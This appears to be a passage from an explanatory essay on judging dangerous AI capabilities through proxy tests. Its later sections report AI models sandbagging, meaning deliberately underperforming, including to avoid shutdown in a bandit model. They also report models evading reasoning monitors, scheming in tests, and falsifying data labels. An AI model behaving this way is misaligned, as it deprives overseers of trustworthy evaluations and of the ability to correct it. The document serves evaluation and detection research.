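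The obvious way to test the links is to compare the predictions with what happens. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and actual damage doesn't change, its builders should review it. This could work for cyberattacks, which are common, although there is still little data on harm that AI has clearly caused. For biological weapons, they note, the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but that limit is loose. If one expert puts the yearly chance of an attack at 1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent, the chance of ten years without an attack is 90 percent by the first estimate and 35 percent by the second. That difference is too small to settle who is right.

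## Do dangerous capabilities rise and fall with the safe ones?

Experts' estimates of how a benchmark score relates to real harm are hard to check. It is easier to check whether scores on tests of hazardous and harmless skills correlate across many language models. If they do, a model's general ability might be enough to predict its hazardous skills without working out the prerequisites for each one.

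Models that score well on one ordinary test tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. On average, then, a benchmark predicts how models will rank in another category almost as well as it predicts how they will rank in its own.

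The correlation for any one pair is less certain, because Epoch AI required only five models in common. With five models, a measured correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true correlation of anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98.

### Old models and new ones

Release dates inflate these correlations. One benchmark measures the length of tasks a model can complete, and covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL, so scores on this benchmark will correlate with scores on any other that covers a similar range of years. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could differ more from those of other benchmarks.

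Suppose a school gives the same spelling and long-division tests to every year group. Within a year group, good spellers are no better at division than anyone else, but older pupils do better on both tests. Let W be the variance of scores within a year group and B the variance of the year-group averages, with both values the same for the two tests. If the averages rise in step, the correlation across the whole school is

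r = B / (B + W).

When B is three times W, r is 0.75, which is close to Epoch AI's median. But once you know a pupil's age, their spelling score doesn't help you predict how well they can do division.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, estimated how much of the agreement between real benchmarks comes from release dates. Zhu used the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026. (The same model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations.) The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. When Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent.

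The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The adjustment also removes some real progress, because later models are better partly for reasons a test should detect. The main factor was still large after the adjustment, so release dates probably explain only part of the agreement.

Another approach is to compare models from the same period, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) does using four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. A single dimension accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 on. Krakauer suggests that models became more specialized once some of them began to reason at length. Four models are too few to establish that. With so few, the largest dimension must account for at least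 a third of the variation even if the benchmarks have nothing in common.

### One general ability or several

To find such dimensions, researchers often use principal component analysis. It looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among models, then for another sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variation is

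(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

With Zhu's 12 benchmarks and an average correlation of 0.79, the formula gives a first-component share of 81 percent, close to the measured 79.4 percent. So a large first component is mostly another way of describing a high average correlation, and isn't separate evidence that models have one underlying ability.

Researchers disagree about how many dimensions of ability models have. Zhu keeps one, as does *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), where a single factor explains 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krumdick and colleagues found one factor that explained almost 70 percent of the variance and two smaller ones that explained more than expected by chance. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), Maimon, Cohen and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight dimensions, including long-document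 comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study chose which dimensions to keep. Zhu kept only those larger than the dimensions that appear in random data of the same size. Maimon and colleagues used a more generous rule, aiming to explain 85 percent of the variance. Their tasks were also more varied.

Small dimensions can still help predict scores. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For four benchmarks of professional and tool-using work, a single average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation, while three factors explained 81 percent. The three factors also did better on seven of the eight other benchmarks. But they did better only with linear prediction methods. With methods built on decision trees, which fit the data less well, the single average did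 better.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a general component that explained about half of the variance, and a borderline second component. Models that scored high on the second were good at using computers and other tools but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, which Epoch AI takes as a sign of Anthropic's priorities in training. A hazardous skill could vary in the same way, but if it affected only one or two benchmarks out of forty, this kind of analysis would probably treat it as noise.

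### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, directly measured how general ability relates to hazardous knowledge. They calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the first principal component of the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, and compared these scores with the models' WMDP scores. They also compared WMDP scores with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the models.

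| Part of WMDP | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These figures are negative because the paper scores WMDP so that a higher number means a safer model. More capable models answered more questions correctly in all three subjects.

These correlations are high, but they are about what any knowledge test would have produced. The first component explained 70.8 percent of the variance, so a typical benchmark among the twelve correlated with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. Two ordinary tests outside the twelve, one of graduate-level science and one of reading long passages, had correlations of 0.78 and 0.89. The models included a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and Llama 3 with 70 billion, a spread wide enough to inflate every figure in the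 table.

Newer studies test skills closer to hazardous work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' general and biological ability with their accuracy at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. More capable models usually did better. But models that reason before answering often did better than standard models of similar general ability, so the general score did not fully predict troubleshooting accuracy.

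*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested 32 models on biological design and measured how often their output passed checks for hazardous function. This rate correlated at 0.82 with how often a model produced valid designs. Some of that correlation is probably built in, since an invalid design is unlikely to pass the later checks.

The same study shows that refusals can mislead. Across all 32 models, the refusal rate had almost no correlation with the hazard rate (−0.05). The five models that refused more than 90 percent of requests had very low hazard rates, but among the other 27, models that refused more often produced more hazardous output, with a correlation of 0.47. The models that refused some requests were also more capable, and more likely to succeed when they answered.

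Correlations in this field can also change quickly as researchers add models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of how safely AI agents behave. One measure's correlation with general knowledge fell from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for twenty, while other measures from the same test remained strongly correlated. The test measured safe behavior rather than hazardous skill, but 26 models is also a small sample.

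SecureBio now publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines results from its biology tests into one number. The index uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers AI benchmarks in general. SecureBio's dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies and shows scores still rising.

Epoch AI explains that its general index gives each benchmark an S-shaped curve, which maps a model's overall capability to its expected score. This resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. The method assumes a single dimension of capability, so a smooth rise in the biology index can't show that biological skills move together. SecureBio's announcement doesn't report the correlation between the biology index and the general one, but it would almost certainly be high because both indexes have been rising for years.

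### What a correlation can't show

Suppose long division, subtraction and spelling each have a correlation of 0.9 with pupils' general ability and are otherwise unrelated. Any two of them have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Spelling therefore predicts long division just as well as subtraction does, even though pupils don't need spelling to divide.

Evidence for a particular prerequisite has to come from whatever general ability leaves unexplained. The usual measure is the partial correlation. For subtraction (S), long division (D) and general ability (G), it is

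r(S, D given G) = (r_SD − r_SG × r_DG) / √((1 − r_SG²)(1 − r_DG²)).

If r_SD is 0.81, the partial correlation is zero. If r_SD is 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47, which would suggest a specific link between the two skills. But 26 models are too few to distinguish 0.81 from 0.90 reliably. Even a clear partial correlation wouldn't show which skill depends on the other, because swapping S and D doesn't change the result.

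An evaluator can reasonably rely on a correlation without knowing its cause, as long as the correlation holds. For example, if spelling reliably predicts long division, a school can use a spelling test without knowing why it works. But whether the correlation will continue to hold depends on what causes it.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one a developer can break the correlation by working on one ability and neglecting another. Hazardous knowledge is an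 obvious candidate for neglect, since developers have a reason to leave it out.

### Taking the knowledge out

Researchers have deliberately removed much of a model's hazardous knowledge while leaving most of its general knowledge intact. Li and colleagues used unlearning to cut the WMDP biology score of the language model Yi-34B from 76.3 to 30.9 percent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 72.9 to 69.0 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent on both tests, so the model lost about 88 percent of its advantage over guessing in hazardous biology and about 8 percent in general knowledge. A prediction of the new WMDP score based on the MMLU score would have been more than 40 points too high.

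Unlearning may hide knowledge instead of removing it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of further training can consistently undo existing unlearning methods. They therefore tried to keep the knowledge out from the beginning. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

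Their filter started with a list of technical terms drawn from the biology papers that accompany WMDP. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the training text in the main stage. In the final stage of training, a milder version used a small language model to select which of these documents to remove. The researchers replaced the removed text, so all the models trained on the same amount.

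The filtered models had little of the biology knowledge that WMDP tests, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Filtering gives better evidence than unlearning does that general ability can develop without a particular body of hazardous knowledge.

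The models were small, though, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from other facts. The filtered models could also use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. So even if a test without reference material shows that a model lacks a piece of knowledge, the model could still do the task with a search engine.

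Filtering and unlearning results weaken the case for using general ability as a proxy, but they are less informative about closer proxies. Both methods removed the kind of knowledge that WMDP tests, and the earlier check on 122 withheld questions showed that more sensitive knowledge was removed with it. A biology test would have revealed this change, which did not appear in MMLU scores.

A model's general score is most misleading when its training was unusual. If the training data was filtered, the score leads to a false alarm because it overstates the model's knowledge of the filtered subject. It is more dangerous to underestimate a model's knowledge. If someone trains a middling model further on specialized material, its general scores may hardly change while its knowledge of that subject grows.

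### One model, seven tests

Scores on hazard-related tests can also diverge without any deliberate removal. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam with 12 other open models. The models are much closer in ability than those in the Safetywashing study, so the comparison is a harder test of whether scores move together. Most of the tests are the SecureBio ones described earlier.

| Test | Beam's score | Beam's rank among 13 | Highest score |
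|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 1st | 61.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 52.0% | Tied 3rd | 56.4% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% |
| World Class Bio | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragments | 82.1% | 11th | 100% |
| ABC-Bench, evading screening | 27.9% | 11th | 46.2% |
| WMDP chemistry | 62.4% | Not stated | 78.2% |

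Beam did best on the pathogen test and much less well on general molecular biology, which would be surprising if specialized biology strictly required general biology. But Beam's first place means little, because the top five models on the pathogen test were within one percentage point of one another, and with only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points.

The gap in chemistry is much larger. Beam scored nearly 16 points below the leader, GLM-5.3, on WMDP chemistry's 408 questions, which is far more than chance would explain. Reflection probably didn't cause the gap by deliberately removing chemistry knowledge, because it lists training-data filters aimed at particular harms as future work.

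Some of the gap may come from the way Reflection ran the test. Models could reason at length before answering the biology tests, but they couldn't write anything before answering the chemistry test. The evaluators gave each model the question and recorded which of the letters A to D it rated most probable as the next word. Beam is built for reasoning, and this format doesn't use that strength. All 13 models took the chemistry test the same way, so the result does show that Beam recalls less than GLM-5.3 under those conditions, but not how the two would compare if they could reason first.

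The scoring method also matters on the ABC-Bench tasks. Beam ranked 11th on the screening task by average score, but 5th when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each item. On the DNA-fragment task, Beam solved all ten problems at least once. An average measures a model's reliability, but someone trying to misuse a model can try several times and keep the best result.

Results can also diverge among one company's models. GPT-5.5 set the record on the virology test, but SecureBio measured its score on World Class Bio at 53.2 percent, while the older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2 percent on the questions it answered. However, GPT-5.2 Pro refused to answer about 16 percent of the questions, and if it would have gotten those wrong, its real advantage was much smaller.

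### Apollo Research's back-test

A more direct way to judge a proxy is to check, once the target test exists, whether the proxy predicted its results. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports the fullest published check of this kind. The target was *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users.

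In May 2024, Apollo Research built two sets of precursor tests to give early warning. One set tested whether a model could reason about itself and its situation while doing a task. The other tested whether it could keep track of what somebody else knew and act on that. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which a model has a goal and discovers that its developers or users want something different. Every test came in easy, medium and hard versions, with more hints in the easier ones.

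The researchers later ran each test 100 times on each of 22 models and compared success rates on the precursor and scheming tests. They also correlated both with a published score of general ability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the scheming tests. The correlation for the scheming tests wasn't statistically significant, and with 22 models its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.7.

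The precursor scores mostly followed general ability, and the target scores followed it much less closely, if at all. Precursor scores predicted scheming scores with a low R², meaning that they explained little of the variation. Predicting the easy scheming tests from the easy precursors worked best, but the researchers note that someone making a real forecast wouldn't have known in advance which combination would work.

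A low R² doesn't prove that a precursor is unnecessary, though. In the earlier class of 100 pupils, 80 could subtract, and 40 of them could also do long division. No pupil could divide without being able to subtract. Yet the correlation between the two skills is only 0.41, and R² is 0.17, because half of the pupils who could subtract couldn't divide. An early warning has to catch every case where the dangerous skill develops, even if it also flags cases where it doesn't.

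The researchers also tested 10 thresholds for the precursors and 10 for the scheming tests at each level of difficulty, which makes 100 pairs per level. A *miss* was a model that scored below the precursor threshold but above the scheming threshold. Some pairs produced few misses, but often for trivial reasons, such as a scheming threshold so high that hardly any model could reach it. Many of the more useful pairs produced misses. The researchers judged the error rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions, and these rates are stronger evidence against the precursors than the low R².

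Even if a threshold had missed none of 22 models, the true miss rate could still have been as high as one in eight, at the 95 percent confidence level. That calculation treats the models as independent, but they aren't, because they come from the same few companies.

Much of the trouble came from the hard precursors, which the researchers describe as neutral or misleading, while they describe the easy versions as somewhat useful. Without hints, solving a hard precursor often required one unusual insight, such as noticing that something had interfered with the model's own output. Very capable models often didn't check for this and scored zero.

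In diagnostic-model terms, the hard precursors had a very high slip rate. Suppose 95 percent of models with a skill fail a test anyway, and all models without it fail. A failure then multiplies the odds that the skill is missing by only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. The Q-matrix was also incomplete, because the test required an insight outside the skill it was supposed to measure.

The scheming tests measured both whether a model could scheme and whether it was inclined to. A model with every prerequisite could score zero because it had no tendency to deceive, and no precursor test of ability could have predicted that. The low correlations may therefore be due as much to the target tests as to the precursors. Inclination matters less in tests of chemistry knowledge, where it affects scores mainly through refusals and deliberate wrong answers.

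Apollo Research presents the work as a research note, less rigorous than its published papers, and calls it one small piece of evidence. Both sets of tests could be better, and other precursor tests might not have the same faults. But no other developer of precursor tests seems to have published a comparable check, so there is little reason to assume that other precursors work better.

### Testing the target directly

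Apollo Research recommends measuring a capability directly wherever possible, and trying to build a direct test before choosing a precursor. This is good advice for scheming, because the direct tests use invented situations and nobody gets hurt when a model succeeds.

The advice is harder to follow for weapons-related skills, because a direct test could produce the material the evaluator wants to keep from spreading. Tests that stop short of the full task are safer but can be uninformative. For example, Reflection ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific background had five hours to write a plan for hazardous laboratory work, which nobody then carried out. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another open model. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person accounted for about 85 percent of the Kimi group's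 total. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. A trial in which nearly everyone scores zero can support that conclusion for novices like these, but it provides little evidence about which model has more relevant knowledge or how close either is to being useful.

Evaluators therefore have to rely on proxies for most weapons-related skills, and the evidence favors proxies close to the target skill. Yi-34B's general ability did not reflect its loss of biology knowledge, and Beam's biology scores would have poorly predicted its chemistry score. Using several proxies in the same subject is also safer than using one, because a fault such as Apollo Research's hidden insight is unlikely to affect them all.

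Even with a close proxy, evaluators need to compare it occasionally with the dangerous capability itself, perhaps on a few models in a secure facility. They would have to repeat the comparison when developers change their training methods, because a new data filter or source of specialized data could alter the relation between the two.

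## What if the model answers badly on purpose?

Every estimate described so far assumes that the model answers as well as it can. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, does the most damage to the method's strongest inference, which is that a model lacking a prerequisite also lacks the target skill. A model that consistently gives wrong answers on one basic skill would seem to lack every skill that depends on it, and it wouldn't have to hide those skills because nobody would test them.

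Take the earlier example in which a pupil is equally likely to have neither skill, addition only, or both addition and multiplication. Three wrong answers on addition lowered the probability of multiplication to 0.2 percent. Now suppose that one in twenty of the pupils with both skills imitates a pupil who can't add. Their answers look just like ignorance, so no number of addition problems can lower the probability of multiplication below

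0.05 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.048.

An evaluator who ignored sandbagging would report a figure about 25 times too low after three wrong answers. The figure's lower limit comes from how likely the evaluator thought sandbagging was before the test. If the model imitates ignorance perfectly, its answers can't correct that prior probability.

### Whether models sandbag without being told to

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that people can make frontier models do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities without lowering their general performance. A model would need some reason of its own to do badly on purpose without being instructed to.

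Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, describe one possible reason mathematically. An agent goes through a series of safety tests and earns more points for more dangerous behavior. If its total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it, and it loses everything. If it stays below the threshold, they release it, and it can earn an average of μ points in each of T′ further rounds. A rational agent will hold back when

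β(h + T′μ) ≥ ε.

Here h is the model's score so far, β is how much holding back improves its chance of release, and ε is the most it can lose during the tests by holding back. In the researchers' simulations, the most dangerous action earned 78.4 points on average. With 100 rounds after release, T′μ is 7,840. Improving the chance of release by one percentage point is then worth at least 78 points, about what the most dangerous action earns in one round.

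This shows that sandbagging could be rational, but not that any model does it. The agent has to want the dangerous outcome, know the rule and keep track of its total. Evaluators can make the total hard to track by asking each question in a new conversation. Dyer and colleagues propose a statistical test to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence, but they have tried it only on simulated agents.

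Developers' reports from 2026 contain little sign of unprompted sandbagging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that another model graded 800 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging and rated none above 1 out of 10. Of the transcripts, 500 came from chemical and biological tests of a version without refusal training and 300 from cybersecurity tests.

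If the grader recognized every case, finding none in 800 would put the true rate below about 0.4 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If it recognized only one in ten, the limit would be about 4 percent. Anthropic calls the check lightweight. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was better than most earlier Claude models at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

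*Sandbagging*, a web summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an earlier review of 1,000 transcripts. In one case, the model submitted a worse answer than it could have given, without being told to. It seems to have been trying to avoid looking suspicious rather than to hide an ability, but a diagnostic model would have counted the answer as evidence of a missing skill whatever the motive.

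OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly reports how models behave when someone asks them to sandbag. OpenAI told two models to underperform on WMDP, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. Human experts score about 60 percent, so few evaluators would have concluded that the models lacked the knowledge.

The detection results are more worrying. OpenAI had another model read the written reasoning and look for sandbagging on questions that the tested model had answered correctly without the instruction. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all such cases for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer than 11 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's general-purpose monitor caught almost none for either. Some missed cases may have been ordinary slips, but slips would have affected both models' results. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert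 sandbagging reliably.

The same document includes one result from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, on unprompted dishonesty. In a simulated study of AI welfare, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Falsifying a label is giving a wrong answer deliberately, though it is different from hiding a skill. Apollo was cautious about Astra's low rate, partly because Astra mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned.

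### Improbable patterns of answers

A model's answers may reveal sandbagging even if its reasoning does not. A *person-fit statistic* measures how likely a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given their estimated ability. Someone who solves hard problems but fails easy ones gets a low value, even if their total score looks normal.

A common version starts with the log-likelihood of the whole pattern,

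l = Σ [x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)],

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the chance of a right answer from item response theory. The statistic l_z is l minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation.

The pupil of ability 0 from the first example of item response theory had an 82 percent chance of solving a subtraction problem and an 18 percent chance of solving a long-division problem. If that pupil gets two of each, the probability of solving both subtraction problems and neither division problem is about 45 percent, with an l_z of 0.94. The reverse pattern has a probability of about 0.1 percent and an l_z of −4.2. The total score is two out of four in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the patterns apart.

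*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests this statistic on language models, using 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of how often models refuse, and counting each refusal as a right answer. The researchers set the cutoff so that l_z would flag 10 percent of 171 ordinary models. They then told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every request or only on some.

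| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| One category of requests | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Requests containing a particular phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every request | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Selective sandbagging stands out because it makes a model inconsistent. A model that changes its behavior everywhere can look like an ordinary model of a different ability, so l_z missed about two thirds of those runs. The rate also varied with the wording of the instruction, from 18 percent to 70 percent. These figures are rough because each row has only about 30 runs.

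To catch the uniform cases, the researchers compared each model's ability on a 40-question test with an earlier estimate. The median shift was 1.69 units on the ability scale for uniform sandbagging, but only 0.24 to 0.35 for selective sandbagging. This comparison caught 84 percent of the uniform runs. Together, the two checks caught 94 to 97 percent of every type of sandbagging run, although adding a second check can only increase the number of honest models flagged.

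This comparison requires an earlier estimate from a time when the model was answering normally. An evaluator may have one for a hosted model that people have used for months. A newly trained model has no history, and that is when a company most needs to know whether the model is dangerous. The comparison would also miss a model that had always answered badly on purpose, because its new answers would match its old ones.

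These results are limited evidence about hidden skills for two more reasons. First, the researchers only prompted the models to sandbag, and they warn that their tests might not catch a model trained to evade detection. Second, the test items measured refusal of harmful requests, so the models sandbagged by feigning caution, which raised their scores. A model hiding its knowledge of chemistry would instead have to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, and nobody has shown that l_z would detect that equally well.

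### Scores below chance

Clinical psychologists have another check for people who may be faking an impairment. On questions with two options, a person who doesn't know the answers will get about half of them right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score of 15 or lower out of 50 only about 0.3 percent of the time, so someone who scores that low more likely knew many of the answers and avoided them.

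The check seldom flags honest people, but it misses many dishonest ones, because most people who fake an impairment don't score low enough to trigger it. It would also have missed the instructed sandbagging on WMDP, where accuracy stayed far above chance.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the check on three small language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, first normally and then with an instruction to underperform. Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. Accuracy stayed above that in all 12 combinations of model and subject, and the lowest was 15.6 percent.

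Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to answer badly. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse, but by shifting toward the middle of the list rather than avoiding the right answers. It chose option E or F 58 percent of the time. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points.

The two models that had ignored a general request to do badly could still recognize likely answers and avoid them. When Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, they scored between 2 and 12 percent, mostly far below chance.

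Llama's preference for E could have come from the original order of the options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by rotating the options on 2,000 questions. The model chose E 51 percent of the time with the original order and 50 percent of the time after every option had moved. Its accuracy was 72 percent when the right answer was at E and 4 percent when it was at A.

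Evaluators can measure such a shift with normalized entropy,

H = −Σ p log p / log 10,

where p is the share of answers at each of the ten positions. H is 1 when the answers are evenly spread and 0 when they are all at one position. Llama's value fell from 0.97 to 0.68. The calculation is cheap and requires only the answers, but Cacioli notes that the evidence comes from one model and that the false-alarm rate is unknown. The size of the effect isn't stable either. The first study had found only 32 percent of answers at E, with the same model and the same questions.

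*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) compared six instructions on two Llama models. Given the most complicated instruction, one model chose option I 99.9 percent of the time and the other 87.4 percent. Both also chose I when given the answer format but no question, so the instruction seems to have stopped them from using the questions.

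An ordinary instruction to sandbag had a milder effect. Both models favored one position, but they were still more likely to solve the questions they had solved when answering normally, with a correlation of about 0.37. This makes the sandbagging harder to detect with person-fit statistics, because a model that still does better on easy questions than on hard ones will tend to look like a weaker honest model. Larger models might also underperform without favoring any position, and entropy wouldn't reveal that.

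### Honest models that look dishonest

Person-fit statistics can flag a model that solves a problem while failing a skill the problem requires. Gierl, Wang and Zhou used one such statistic to check SAT answers against a skill hierarchy. But language models often solve problems while failing the prerequisites, even when nobody has told them to underperform. In the comparison with students, the model that followed the prerequisite order most closely had solved every prerequisite for fewer than half of the questions it solved.

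Suppose 1 percent of models sandbag, and 90 percent of those break the prerequisite order. If only 5 percent of honest models break it too, then a broken order raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 1 percent to about 15 percent. If half of honest models break it, the probability rises to less than 2 percent, so a broken order is almost no evidence of sandbagging.

Evaluators can control how many honest models they wrongly flag by setting the cutoff from honest models' answers, as the refusal study did. But the more irregular those answers are, the more irregular a sandbagging model's answers must be to stand out. The refusal study may have been an easy case, because very irregular patterns were rarer among its honest models than a standard bell curve predicts. If l_z followed that curve, the lowest 10 percent of honest models would have values below −1.28, but the actual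 cutoff was −0.87. This may be partly because estimating ability from the same answers makes any pattern look more typical. The results on mathematics prerequisites suggest that honest models' answers could be much more irregular on a test of knowledge.

Looking at whole skills instead of single questions helps, because slips alone are unlikely to explain why a model that can multiply fails nearly every addition problem. But models can have gaps like this without answering badly on purpose. During training, some models could do a combined task before they could do one of its parts, and the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text lacked biology knowledge that their general ability seemed to imply. A person-fit test might well flag such models by mistake.

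An evaluator who only wants to estimate the target skill doesn't need to know why a model fails basic questions but passes harder ones. If a pupil multiplies correctly but fails at addition, the failures are a poor reason to rule out long division, whether the pupil slipped, pretended or learned multiplication some other way. The most dangerous case is a model that deliberately fails both the basic and the harder questions. Its answers fit the prerequisite graph just as an ignorant model's would, so comparing them with the graph won't expose the deception.

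### Restoring the score

Refusals are easier to correct for than sandbagging because evaluators can see them. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate of what a model can do. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge related to biological threats, this raised Astra's score from 63 to 90 percent, above the expert baseline of 80 percent. The same correction doesn't work for sandbagging, because any wrong answer might be deliberate, and counting all of them as successes would give every model 100 percent.

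An evaluator could instead try to restore the model's normal performance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with several ways of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and another team had to identify those two. The first team also gave the three honest models odd but harmless habits that made them look suspicious.

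In the first phase, the investigators had 160 hours of staff time to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three honest ones. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same number they would have got right by accusing every model.

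Reading transcripts and changing prompts worked on simpler models in a practice round, but not in the main game. Detectors that looked for signs of deception in a model's internal activity did better. They correctly pointed to one sandbagging model, but also raised false alarms. The decoys partly explain the high number of false accusations, since honest models don't normally have habits designed to mislead investigators. The game had only five models and one team of investigators, which is too few to give a reliable error rate.

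Training was the most useful method. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models returned to full performance. Some honest models' scores rose too, so the investigators couldn't treat a rise as proof of sandbagging. That ambiguity matters less to an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is usually the better estimate of capability, whether the lower one came from deceit or from unfamiliarity with the test.

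Proxy items have an advantage here because writing out a correct answer to a safe question does no harm. But an evaluator would need a training example for each test, because when Taylor and colleagues trained the models on tests where they weren't sandbagging, the models' hidden performance on other tests didn't return. Outside evaluators would also need permission to train the model, which companies with closed models may not give.

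Taylor and colleagues caution that their sandbagging models may have been easier to restore than a model that underperforms because of its own goals. All came from a single Llama model, and the tests had clear right answers. If a score doesn't rise after training, the model may lack the skill, or the training may have failed. In the arithmetic example, a method that exposed nine in ten of the pretending pupils would lower the upper limit on the probability that a pupil can multiply from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.
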